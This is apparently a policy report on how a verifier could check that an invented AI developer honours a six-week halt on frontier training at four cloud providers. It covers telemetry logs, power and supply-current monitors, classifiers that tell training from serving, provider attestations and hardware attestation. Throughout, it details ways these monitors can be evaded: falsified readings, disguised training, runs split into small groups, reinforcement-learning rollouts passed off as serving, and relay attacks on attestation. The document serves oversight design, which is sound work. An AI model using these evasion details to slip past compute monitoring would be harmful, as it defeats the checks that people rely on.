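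For a job on mixed chips, the Commission averages the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. The resulting estimate can be very inaccurate if utilisation differs between types. Suppose a job uses 1,000 H100s at 60% utilisation and 1,000 GB200 GPUs at 20%. The average peak speed is 1,745 trillion operations per second and the average utilisation is 40%, which gives a total of 1.40 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The true figure is 1.09 × 10¹⁸, so the estimate is 28% too high. Calculating each type separately and adding the results avoids this error.

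### The compute provisioning audit

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes turning this calculation into a regular inspection, called a compute provisioning audit. The cloud provider would first gather its allocation logs and its billing or usage records under each customer's unique identifier, along with any readings of utilisation or power. It would then apply the formula. If it had no utilisation readings, it could multiply billed chip-hours by a default utilisation or estimate the computation from power draw. It would then add up each customer's jobs, check the total against billed chip-hours, and report to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor twice a year.

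The proposal, published in September, is meant for export controls, in case the US limits how much computing foreign cloud providers may sell to certain customers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and think it could be in place within about a year.

A six-week halt requires daily reports. The verifier should also receive the underlying records and repeat the calculation, since a provider might make mistakes or want to protect a large customer. A default utilisation would be too crude. If D assumed 40% and the true figure was 20%, its estimate would exceed the true amount by seven times the clause's limit. The reports should include the peak rate of computation as well as the total. Heim and colleagues point out that the rate can reveal a large run even if the developer moves it from one provider to the next to keep each provider's total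 below a threshold.

The check against billed hours is well worth copying, though a mismatch can have an innocent cause. According to Oracle's *Cloud Compute FAQ*, customers keep paying for most types of GPU server after stopping them. If D bills for 1,000 hours and its activity log covers 600, the servers may have been off for the other 400 or somebody may have deleted the readings, and a power meter can show which happened.

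### How the rental arrangement affects the records

In a managed service, the provider runs much of the software that puts jobs on chips and can collect detailed readings. AWS's service for running finished models, described in *Amazon SageMaker AI detailed observability for inference endpoints*, gathers data from the chips, the servers and the serving software, and labels it by server and by the address that receives customers' requests. CoreWeave installs Nvidia's chip-monitoring tool on every server in its managed service, and customers don't have to set anything up. On another AWS managed service, described in *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026), customers have to turn on the chip readings.

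A customer that rents ordinary virtual machines gets less usage data by default. AWS's *Monitor your instances using CloudWatch* lists standard readings every five minutes, which cover the main processor and network traffic but not the AI chips. To record AI chip use, the customer has to run a monitoring program inside its virtual machine. Crusoe, a smaller AI cloud, also requires an installed program, according to its *Metrics* page. Crusoe records readings every 60 seconds and keeps them for 30 days, so by the end of a six-week halt, those from the first 12 days would be gone.

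Frontier developers often lease whole clusters as bare metal, physical servers without the provider's software. Oracle installs nothing on such servers. Oracle's *High Performance Computing Metrics* describes a plugin that, when enabled, records chip activity, memory use, power draw and traffic between servers every ten seconds. Because the developer controls the server, it could presumably disable the plugin. The provider would then lose the detailed readings but still have cluster-level ones from its own power meters and, usually, its network switches.

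At a site that the developer operates itself, the only independent records may be those of the electricity and internet suppliers. The example in NVIDIA's *Observability Stack Configuration* keeps readings for 90 days, but the operator could change this to one day in a configuration file. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer with its own data centre could claim to use 80% of it for inference and 20% for training while devoting the whole site to one training run. The best remedy is probably for the verifier to install its own meters on the power supply and network, and to receive chip readings as the chips produce them. CoreWeave already lets customers forward readings to outside systems.

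### The log a halt needs

Each provider should supply the following for every chip that the invented developer holds.

| Record | Fields | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Developer's identifier, account, chip type and serial number, building, rack, start and end of use | At every change |
| Chip activity | Matrix-unit activity, clock speed, memory in use, memory traffic, power, temperature | Every 10 seconds |
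| Network | Bytes in and out of each server and switch port; bytes in and out of the building | Every 10 seconds |
| Power supply | Draw of each rack and each building | Every 10 seconds |
| Events | Restarts, faults, repairs, changes to monitoring software | As they happen |
| Billing | Chip-hours charged | Every day |

Nvidia's counter for matrix-unit activity averages over 30 seconds at most, so Pedersen and colleagues advise collecting it at least that often. Collecting it every 10 seconds would match Oracle's current practice. Google's and Amazon's chips have different counters, so those providers would have to explain how their counters correspond to the fields in the table.

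The volume of data is manageable. If each chip produces ten readings every ten seconds, a million chips produce a million readings per second. CoreWeave collects over 200 million per second across its customers. At two bytes per reading after compression, eight weeks of data from these million chips would take up about 10 terabytes.

Paragraph 10 of the halt clause requires providers to keep these records until a year after the halt ends, but ordinary settings would delete the detailed readings sooner. AWS keeps one-minute readings for 15 days, then only coarser averages for up to 15 months. An hourly average is the same whether a chip ran at full speed for half the hour or at half speed throughout. Providers should therefore copy the original readings to separate storage every day.

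All timestamps should be in UTC, and the four providers' clocks should agree to within a second. If B's clock ran ten minutes ahead of C's, a job that stopped at B and restarted at C might seem to run at both at once. The developer can change the clock on a bare-metal server, so the provider's collection system should also record when each reading arrived.

To make later changes detectable, the provider can link its records with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. For each batch of readings, the provider calculates

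*h*ᵢ = *H*(batch *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous batch's code. It sends the latest code to the verifier every hour. If anyone then edits or removes an old batch, the codes no longer match those the verifier holds. This doesn't help if the readings were false when the provider first recorded them.

The log should begin on December 21, the date in paragraph 10. The two weeks before the halt give the verifier a baseline, such as how much power a busy or idle chip uses at each site. Those weeks include Christmas and New Year, when business customers probably send fewer requests than usual, so the verifier should also ask for whatever records the providers still have from November. Otherwise, it might mistake the return to work in January for suspicious activity.

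### Missing and altered readings

The developer may be able to falsify readings from its own servers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that current GPUs provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful adversary can modify or virtualise the chips. So the verifier has to compare the readings with something the developer doesn't control, and metered power is the obvious choice.

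Suppose the baseline shows that a busy chip at provider C uses 0.9 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and an idle one uses 0.3. One night, C's activity log lists 100,000 chips as busy and 50,000 as idle. The site should draw 105 megawatts, but the meter reads 117. Since a busy chip uses 0.6 kilowatts more than an idle one, the extra 12 megawatts would be enough to run 20,000 of the chips listed as idle.

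The discrepancy might also be an error in the estimate. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) presents a model that predicts a server's power draw from the operations it performs, with an average error of 11.5%. Estimates based on the manufacturer's maximum rating were off by 27–37%. An 11.5% error on 105 megawatts is 12 megawatts, which could account for the whole discrepancy at C. A hidden job on 6,890 chips could reach the clause's limit in six weeks while adding only about 4 megawatts.

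This is why the log includes the power draw of each rack. A rack of idle chips at C should use about a third as much power as a busy one, a difference much too large to attribute to the model. Rack meters are less useful for counting operations, because power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. They would reveal busy chips logged as idle, but probably not training logged as serving.

The verifier can also use network records to check for missing readings. Data that leaves one server should arrive at another, so the bytes sent and received within a cluster should nearly match. If somebody deletes the readings of 5,000 servers, the remaining readings may show traffic with machines that have no records. If those 5,000 servers communicated only with each other, the verifier would need the counters on the provider's switches to notice the deletion.

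Some readings will be missing for ordinary reasons, such as a repair or a crash in the monitoring program. Even 1% of the developer's chip-hours could be enough for a training run above the limit, but a large run needs many connected chips at the same time, so gaps of a few minutes scattered across four providers would be nearly useless for one. The verifier should worry much more if 7,000 neighbouring chips stop reporting together for days, and should assume they were running at full speed until the provider explains the gap.

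## Telling hidden training from permitted serving

Even complete logs can show only that 7,000 chips were busy for six weeks. If the developer says the chips were serving customers, the verifier needs workload classification to check this, which means inferring from measurements whether a job is training, serving or something else.

### Why the two leave different traces

After the forward pass, training adds a backward pass to work out corrections to the weights, then applies them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that no disguise can remove this extra work. A developer can spread the energy use over a longer period or train less, but training on a million tokens will always take more energy than serving them.

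The verifier doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed, so it has to look for patterns over time instead of comparing energy totals. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 and found that the weight update was the most recognisable part of training. The current dips briefly during an update, probably because the chip spends most of that time moving data in and out of memory.

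In a large training job, thousands of chips calculate and exchange corrections in step, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which power falls by about 30% during each exchange. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, the site's power draw swung by tens of megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Network records should also show these large exchanges, which separate copies of a model don't need when serving customers.

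Serving has two phases. A chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time and spends much of that time waiting for memory. Customers send requests at irregular times, and the serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the load has no steady rhythm.

Prompt processing is hard to distinguish from training because it closely resembles training's forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and compared the number of operations per byte of memory traffic. About 35% were in the same range as training, so this ratio can't separate training from other work.

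### The telemetry experiment

In June, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the readings that Nvidia chips already produce are enough to detect training. They did 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, using about 117 chip-hours. No machine had more than eight chips. In 867 of the runs they trained models, which ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights, and they disguised 421 of the training runs. Another 352 runs used finished models, and 185 were unrelated work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

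They took nine readings from each chip every second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the amount of data going each way between the chip and the rest of the server. Collecting these readings doesn't noticeably slow the job or reveal code, data or weights. They split the readings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each, and fed them to a classifier of 400 decision trees, which voted on whether the window showed training.

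The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It identified 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. On undisguised jobs, it was at least 99.4% accurate when trained on eight chip models and tested on a ninth.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. Some disguises changed how hard the chip worked or how much memory it used, some imitated other kinds of job, and some mixed training with serving. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A real developer would use one that the verifier hadn't seen, so the more useful test leaves each family of disguises out of the classifier's examples in turn. In that test, the classifier recognised 92.2% of disguised training on average. It did worst on the two families designed by an evader who had studied how it worked, detecting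 43% of one and 87% of the other.

Training on several chips at once was much easier to spot, and the classifier recognised at least 99.6% of it even when the disguise was new. This result matters more for the halt than the worst single-chip results, because a run that breaks the 10²⁵ FLOP limit needs thousands of chips.

All these figures assume that the readings are genuine. An independent power meter can expose false readings and also help expose disguises. Rahman and Tajdari compared one desktop computer's chip readings with a meter at the wall socket and found that several disguises made the main processor work hard. With these disguises, the computer drew 180–230 watts more than the AI chip's reading, compared with 68–80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific jobs.

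The false alarms are a bigger problem. The invented developer has 995,000 chips outside the permitted training cluster. If all of them were only serving customers, the classifier, at a 3.06% error rate, would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them at any moment.

### Kimpson's supply-current experiment

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a signature check, in which the verifier records what permitted work looks like on the developer's own chips and later flags anything that differs. The verifier doesn't have to learn what training looks like or anticipate how it might be disguised. To evade the check, a developer has to make training look like one of its declared jobs, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

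*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a November test of this on one H200 running a model with 168 million weights, tiny by frontier standards. A coil clamped around the chip's supply cable measured the current, so the readings never passed through software that the operator controlled. Kimpson recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, serving, training, or training disguised in one of five ways.

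The monitoring software learned only from idling, prompt processing and token generation. It scored each five-second window by how unusual it was. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of permitted work, so that only 5% of the windows in those recordings exceeded it. The software flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training.

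Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, with a new window starting every second and an alarm whenever it flagged three windows out of five. The test day included episodes of training, from 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, alternating with serving on the same chip. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The median excludes 47 episodes that began while an earlier alarm was still on, which Kimpson counted as detected.

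The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the chip was idle. This is weak evidence about false alarms during serving, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated tokens for only about 28 minutes. The false-alarm rate during serving could be as high as 6.3 an hour, the upper end of Kimpson's 95% range.

The check relies on a reference recording of permitted work, made on chips the developer controls. If the recording leaves out something the developer legitimately does, the mistake is obvious. When the reference included only token generation, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

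If the developer secretly trains during the recordings used to set the monitor's threshold, the verifier may never notice. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor completely missed one of the hidden training runs. It still flagged over 99% of undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so testing it with an ordinary training job wouldn't have exposed the fault.

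Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, spread it over several days, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. In one check, a monitor using a reference made from a few minutes of serving on one day flagged 29% of the serving on other days. The hypothetical developer would still be pretraining on 300,000 chips in the two weeks before the halt, so the verifier should choose which chips to record and confirm what they are running.

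An alarm shows only that the chip was doing something undeclared, which may not be training. Kimpson's monitor sounded an alarm almost continuously during harmless non-AI work. A developer that launched a new model or changed its serving software might therefore need a new recording.

### False alarms on 100,000 chips

If each of provider D's 100,000 chips independently produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours (about 0.114 an hour), the verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or 11 million over the six-week halt. Even if an inspector could clear each one in ten minutes, D alone would need about 1,900 inspectors on duty at all times. At 6.3 false alarms an hour per chip, the verifier would receive 630,000 an hour.

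The verifier doesn't need to investigate each chip separately, because a job large enough to break the limit would set off thousands of alarms together. If each false alarm lasts a minute, about two chips in a group of 1,000 would be in alarm by chance at a typical moment. If the verifier responded only when 100 were in alarm at once, independent errors would almost never trigger a response, but a hidden job running on the whole group would. The verifier should group chips by network traffic rather than by their location in the building, because otherwise a developer could use ten chips in each of 700 racks and stay below the threshold in every group.

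Real errors wouldn't be independent, though. A software update could change the behaviour of 50,000 chips in the same minute and set off an alarm for all of them. The verifier could compare the alarms with the developer's schedule of updates, but the developer could start a hidden job at the same time as an update.

Waiting for evidence to build up is another way to reduce false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated the power draw of a whole site and wrote software to track training's once-a-second rhythm as it drifted. The software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings when the operator didn't try to hide them. They set the software to flag 1% of five-minute windows from a site doing only its declared work, which would still mean about three false alarms per site per day.

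To reduce these further, they combined the windows. For each window, they calculated *p*, roughly the share of clean windows that score at least as high, and converted it into

*e* = 1/(2√*p*).

The combined test multiplied the values of *e* as the windows came in and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.01 gives *e* = 5, so five of these in a row are enough. An ordinary clean window with *p* = 0.5 gives about 0.7, which makes the product smaller. In theory, a clean site has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever setting off the alarm, and 3 of 2,000 simulated clean days set it off. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small real training run, the same disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93%.

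Three changes would be needed to use this method in the invented halt:

- The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The halt's log records power every ten seconds, which is enough to check whether chips are busy but far too slow to show the rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also needs faster readings than the log provides.
- Each meter should cover fewer chips. The smallest share of a site's AI power draw that the simulated training run took up was 20%, but a hidden job on 6,890 chips would be about 7% of one of B's sites and 2% of A's larger site. To keep the job above 20%, each meter could cover at most about 34,000 chips.
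- The meters should cover only the developer's serving chips. Otherwise, they would also pick up training by other tenants, or by the developer's own permitted cluster.

Total electricity use is much weaker evidence than this rhythm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, this was 116% of the machine's declared capacity; it could exceed 100% because the hidden work could use a faster number format. Under the strictest conditions, which included rerunning the declared work, it was 5.9%. For a million H100s at peak speed, 5.9% is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks, or about twenty times the clause's limit.

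The verifier could also put coils on only a random sample of chips. If a hidden job occupied 6,890 of the 995,000 chips, a sample of about 430 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Cloud providers could install the coils without telling the developer which chips had them. The sample would produce about 50 false alarms an hour at Kimpson's rate, but a chip that was training for weeks would set off alarms far more often than its neighbours.

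Nobody has tested these arrangements on a large cluster. Kimpson never put one coil on several chips or combined alarms from different chips, and the site-level method has only worked on simulated data. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham had to build their own model of serving and haven't compared it with a real site.

### Reinforcement learning

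Reinforcement learning would give a dishonest developer the best cover, because it spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, often with the same software used to serve customers. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) report in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that generating attempts took from 49% to over 90% of the time for each training step, depending on the task and answer length. The engineering guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) also attributes most of the time to generation.

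Suppose the invented developer updates a model on the 5,000-chip cluster where it is allowed to train, and generates the attempts elsewhere. If it keeps one attempt in ten, the rule of thumb used earlier gives 20 operations of generation for every 6 of training, so about 17,000 other chips could keep the cluster busy. Those chips would appear to be serving, but in six weeks they alone would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the limit.

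Neither experiment included reinforcement learning workloads. A better classifier might not help anyway, because the chips that generate answers never do a backward pass, so it would be accurate to classify them as only running a model. The verifier needs to know where those chips get their weights and tasks, and where their answers go.

*Timing.* Customers decide when to send requests, whereas in reinforcement learning the training software sends out tasks in batches. In the simplest systems, the next update waits for the slowest attempts, so chips that finish early sit idle until they all start again together. This pattern would be unusual in a service for customers, but many newer systems keep generating during updates, partly to avoid the idle time.

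Chips that serve a model can keep the same weights for weeks, but chips that generate outputs for reinforcement learning need new weights after each update. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up a terabyte. Regular transfers of that size from the permitted cluster to chips supposedly used for serving would be strong evidence of a breach. However, Gholipour and colleagues describe a system that sends only the weights that have changed, fewer than 2% per step, which would cut each transfer from a terabyte to tens of gigabytes.

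*Traffic between clusters.* The attempts going back to the cluster are much harder to detect. A cluster training a model of this size at full speed uses about 670,000 tokens a second, which is less than 3 megabytes a second at four bytes per token. The verifier should therefore concentrate on what leaves the cluster. The halt clause already requires Provider A to log those transfers, and network devices like those proposed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) could show whether the data are weights.

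*Outside customers.* The developer can avoid weight updates during the halt by storing the attempts and training on them afterward. The clause forbids this, but the chips would be doing the same work as when serving. The main remaining clue would be that no customer had asked for the output. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records hashes of the traffic between a cluster and its outside customers, without keeping the text. If a group of chips generated a billion tokens and only a million left the cluster, the developer would have to explain the rest.

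Output that no customer sees might have a good explanation, because the clause lets the developer's own staff use its models, and AI agents that write code can generate huge amounts of text. Putting internal use on separate, labelled chips would at least let the verifier measure how much output needs an explanation. The comparison should be hourly, because the same chip could serve customers in the afternoon and generate attempts for reinforcement learning at night. Gholipour and colleagues describe a system that borrows idle serving chips for this purpose.

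### From one server to a frontier cluster

The experiments show that training and serving leave different traces on the same hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods of hiding the difference reduced training speed by 28–69%. A hidden run slowed that much would need between about 9,600 and 22,000 chips to do the work of 6,890, which would make it easier to find.

A frontier cluster might also give a clearer signal than a single chip. On one A100, training's rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for. In a large cluster, power draw falls much further when chips pause to communicate. Batteries that smooth a site's load to protect the grid would weaken the signal, unless the verifier could measure power between the batteries and the chips.

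Real serving is much more varied than in these tests. Kimpson's chip served one small model, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested prompt processing but not token generation. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once as a gap in their study. A frontier developer may serve dozens of models, dedicate some servers to prompt processing and run large batches of requests overnight. Kimpson, Baker and Graham warn that prompt-only servers and large overnight batches can have a rhythm like training's.

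A classifier that does well on one set of recordings can also fail on another. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was 97% accurate on models it hadn't seen. Kimpson rebuilt two versions from their published data and tested them on new recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained on examples of disguises flagged all prompt processing as training. The other wrongly flagged 2.4% of it but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

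The chips and software would also differ from those tested. All three experiments used only Nvidia chips, while Anthropic also relies on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Rahman and Tajdari wrote their disguises in a standard programming framework and didn't test custom low-level code, which a frontier developer has the staff to write.

The invented developer's last two weeks of pretraining would allow a much larger test. From December 21 to January 3, 300,000 chips at A's larger site would be training while most of the others served customers. The verifier could run each method on both groups and count its mistakes, including on TPUs or Trainium chips if the developer rents any. This would measure false alarms on real serving, but not how well the methods detect training the developer is trying to hide.

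## What a cloud provider can attest, and how far to trust it

The verifier can ask each cloud provider for a provider attestation, a signed statement about what a named customer did or did not run. How far the verifier can trust it depends on who has checked the records behind it and on what the provider would gain or lose by telling the truth.

### Four grades of assurance

The verifier can take the provider's word, have an auditor check it, collect signed reports from the machines, or install its own measuring devices. The table gives rough estimates for provider A, which supplies 450,000 of the hypothetical developer's chips.

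| Grade | What it proves | Cost for A | Delay | Ready by January 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement signed by an officer | A named person vouches for A's records and can be punished for lying | Staff time | Days | Yes |
| Statement examined by an independent auditor | The records exist, agree with one another and support the statement | $0.3–1 million | Weeks to months | Yes, if the auditor starts in December |
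| Hardware attestation | A genuine machine started approved software | Modest if the chips support it; up to $13.5 billion to replace them if not | Months or longer | On single machines, not across a whole AI cluster |
| Devices the verifier controls | What the chips drew or sent, without relying on A's readings | About $135 million for full coverage; far less for a sample | Weeks for a few hundred sensors; months or longer for full coverage | Only for a sample |

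An officer's signature makes someone responsible for the statement, though it adds no evidence about the chips. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does this for company accounts by requiring the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports. A wilfully false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. The act doesn't cover statements about a customer's computing, so punishment for a false one would have to come from the halt clause or, if the verifier is a federal agency, from the general law against lying to federal officials.

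An auditor would pick chips at random by serial number, find them in A's racks, and trace them through the allocation, power and billing records. Large cloud providers already pay for audits of their security controls, but those audits cover how the provider runs its systems, not what one customer did with them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates the cost of auditing an AI developer at four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months, costs about $300,000–600,000 and relies heavily on the company's own statements. The next takes months, costs $1 million or more and includes records of how the company allocates its computing, but it still can't detect undisclosed training runs. Detecting them requires continuous monitoring over several years, which the paper described as very difficult at the time.

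An audit of A would be narrower, since it would cover one customer's chips for six weeks. But it would have the same weakness, because an auditor who samples A's records can confirm that they are accurate and still miss a run missing from them. The verifier should choose the auditor and pay with money the developer deposits in advance, so that the auditor doesn't depend on A for future work.

The last two cost figures assume a price of $30,000 per H100, which makes A's chips worth about $13.5 billion. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya wants monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, or $135 million for A. This target is for a system that rival governments could rely on, which nobody has built yet. Clamping coils around the supply cables of a few hundred randomly chosen chips would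 be much cheaper.

For a halt starting on January 4, the verifier could realistically get signed, audited statements from all four providers and put coils on a sample of chips.

### A sample attestation for provider A

After the halt, A could sign a statement like the one below. The right-hand column marks the sentences A can support with its own records.

| Sentence | Can A truthfully sign it? |
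|---|---|
| "This statement covers every account that carries the Verifier's identifier for the Developer, from 00:00 UTC on 4 January to 00:00 UTC on 15 February 2027. Annex 1 lists the accounts." | Yes |
| "We searched our records and found no other account in the name of any company or person that the Developer has declared." | Yes, but it doesn't cover undeclared companies |
| "The accounts held 300,000 H100-equivalents at Site 1 and 150,000 at Site 2 throughout, or 453.6 million chip-hours." | Yes |
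| "Of the chips at Site 2, 5,000 formed the training cluster that paragraph 5 permits. Annex 2 logs all transfers in and out." | Yes |
| "Outside that cluster, the largest group of chips that exchanged data continuously for more than an hour contained 512 H100-equivalents." | Yes, if A runs the network switches |
| "We classified the work on the other 445,000 chips from power, network and chip-activity readings. Annex 3 gives the method and its error rates in tests that the Verifier witnessed." | Yes |
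| "In our opinion, those chips were serving finished models or idle." | Only as an opinion |
| "The Developer did no training outside the permitted cluster." | No |
| "Exception: a monitoring failure on 19 January left us without chip-activity readings for 1,200 chips for 11 hours." | Yes |
| "I am A's head of infrastructure and have authority to sign for A. I have asked the staff who keep these records whether they are complete, and they have told me that they are, apart from the exception above." | Yes |
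| "A accepts the penalties in paragraph 12 if this statement is false or leaves out a relevant fact that A knew or would have found by following Annex 3." | Yes, as a promise |

Provider A can sign most of this because it describes A's own equipment. The exception is harmless by itself, though it looks bad. Its 13,200 chip-hours are enough for about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of the halt's limit. A statement covering 450,000 chips for six weeks would be harder to believe if it listed no exceptions.

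"The Developer did no training" is a claim about whether weights changed, and A doesn't see weights. A only knows that it detected no training, using a method that makes mistakes and may never have been tested on the disguise the developer chose. Small jobs are a more serious problem. A group of 512 chips can do a lot of fine-tuning in six weeks. Fourteen such groups, swapping weight updates once a day, could together exceed the halt's limit, and A's statement about the largest connected group would still be true. That statement also doesn't cover chips at providers B, C and D.

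A better statement would give a detection limit, the smallest training job that A would have detected. For example, A might say, "We found no sign of training, and our tests show that we would have detected any job that used 2,000 chips for a day." Such a job performs about 7 × 10²² FLOP. To support this claim, A would have to run training jobs of various sizes, disguised in various ways, before the halt and see which ones its method detected. The verifier could then judge what A might have missed, which it can't do from a flat denial.

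Heavy penalties for an incorrect denial could also lead an honest provider to refuse to sign, or its lawyers to add "to the best of our knowledge". A provider that never looked could truthfully sign a denial with that qualification. The sample therefore makes A liable for lying, hiding what it knows or skipping the agreed checks, but not for an unintended classifier error.

### How hardware attestation works

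In hardware attestation, a chip or server produces a cryptographically signed report about its identity and the software it is running. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that writes standards for such reports, explains the general idea. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe how it works on Intel processors. In outline:

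1. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret key for signing, and issues a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a protected register. Software can add to this register but can't erase it.
3. The verifier sends the machine a random number, so that the machine can't reply with an old report.
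4. The chip signs the random number together with the contents of the register.
5. The verifier checks the signature and certificate, then compares the hashes with those of approved software.

During the halt, the approved software could be a program that serves models and contains no training code. A valid report would be more direct evidence than a power reading because it identifies the program. But somebody has to examine the program first and check whether it lets the developer load other code later. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a hash means little unless it is tied to something like an audit. A developer that updates its serving software every week would need a weekly review. The approved program could also generate attempts for use in reinforcement learning.

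The technology is more mature for single machines than for clusters. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software from the nonprofit OpenMined that uses the H100's security features for confidential evaluations, but only on small systems outside normal production. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes the existing tools as a patchwork. Extending them to a whole data centre would require more research and common standards, along with cameras and access records that outsiders can check.

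Hardware attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Rezabek and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers placed a device between a processor and its memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Some physical attacks have extracted signing keys, and anyone who has such a key can sign a false report. Intel and AMD don't intend their products to resist this kind of tampering, so hardware attestation assumes that whoever holds the machine doesn't tamper with it.

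This assumption is more reasonable for a rented cluster, where the provider holds the machines, than for a site the developer runs itself. Software flaws can also defeat the protection without physical access. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but others are permanent, so the table includes the cost of replacing A's chips.

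### Tying a report to a provider's machine

An ordinary attestation report shows what software is running but not where. Suppose a server at A is secretly training a model. When the verifier requests a report, the server could forward the request to a machine elsewhere that is running approved software, then return that machine's report. The signature would be genuine, so the verifier would wrongly approve the server at A.

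Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance to prevent this. It uses a second security chip, a trusted platform module (TPM), whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. When the server starts, the TPM records the software that controls it. The server then creates a signing key that works only while this software matches the approved version. The protected program puts a hash of the key's public half into its report, which the processor signs. The verifier requests this report and one from the TPM, using the same random number for both, and checks that they match. The provider's certificate identifies the machine, and the shared key shows that both reports came from it.

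A prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors added little delay. It works on bare-metal servers, even if the customer controls all the ordinary software. The verifier would have to repeat the check during the halt, because each report describes the machine at one moment. The verifier would also need a version that covers AI chips, because training happens on those chips and the prototype attests the server's main processor.

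The design relies on the provider to issue certificates honestly and keep attackers away from the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught tampering would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. That argument is reasonable for a bank choosing a cloud, but weaker if the provider owns a large part of the customer it is vouching for.

A cloud provider's report is harder to trust when the provider also designed the chip, as with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A false report about an Nvidia chip in Microsoft's data centre might require help from both companies, or an attack on one of them. Google designs its TPUs and also holds the machines in its data centres, so it might be able to produce a false report alone. The Trusted Computing Group notes that chip makers and operators are less likely to collude when they are separate companies, and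 that more cloud providers are now making their own chips.

### Snapshots of a model's weights

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that tap network traffic, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and government intelligence gathering. Ideally, each layer could catch a violation without the others. Hardware attestation belongs with the chips' security features, and coils on supply cables are physical sensors. A provider's signed statement is the kind of declaration that these layers are meant to test.

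*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design based mainly on chip security. Each chip would occasionally, at random times, save a copy of the model weights held in its memory and record a hash of the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes, and ask the developer for the transcript of the training run that produced each one. They would rerun parts of the training to check whether the transcript was real. They would also look for physical damage, because Shavit assumed that a determined owner could defeat a chip's security but would struggle to do so without leaving marks.

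If inspectors sample the chips once, at the end of the period, the number they need is

*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln[1 − (*H*/(*aTC*)) × (1 − e^(−*fT*))],

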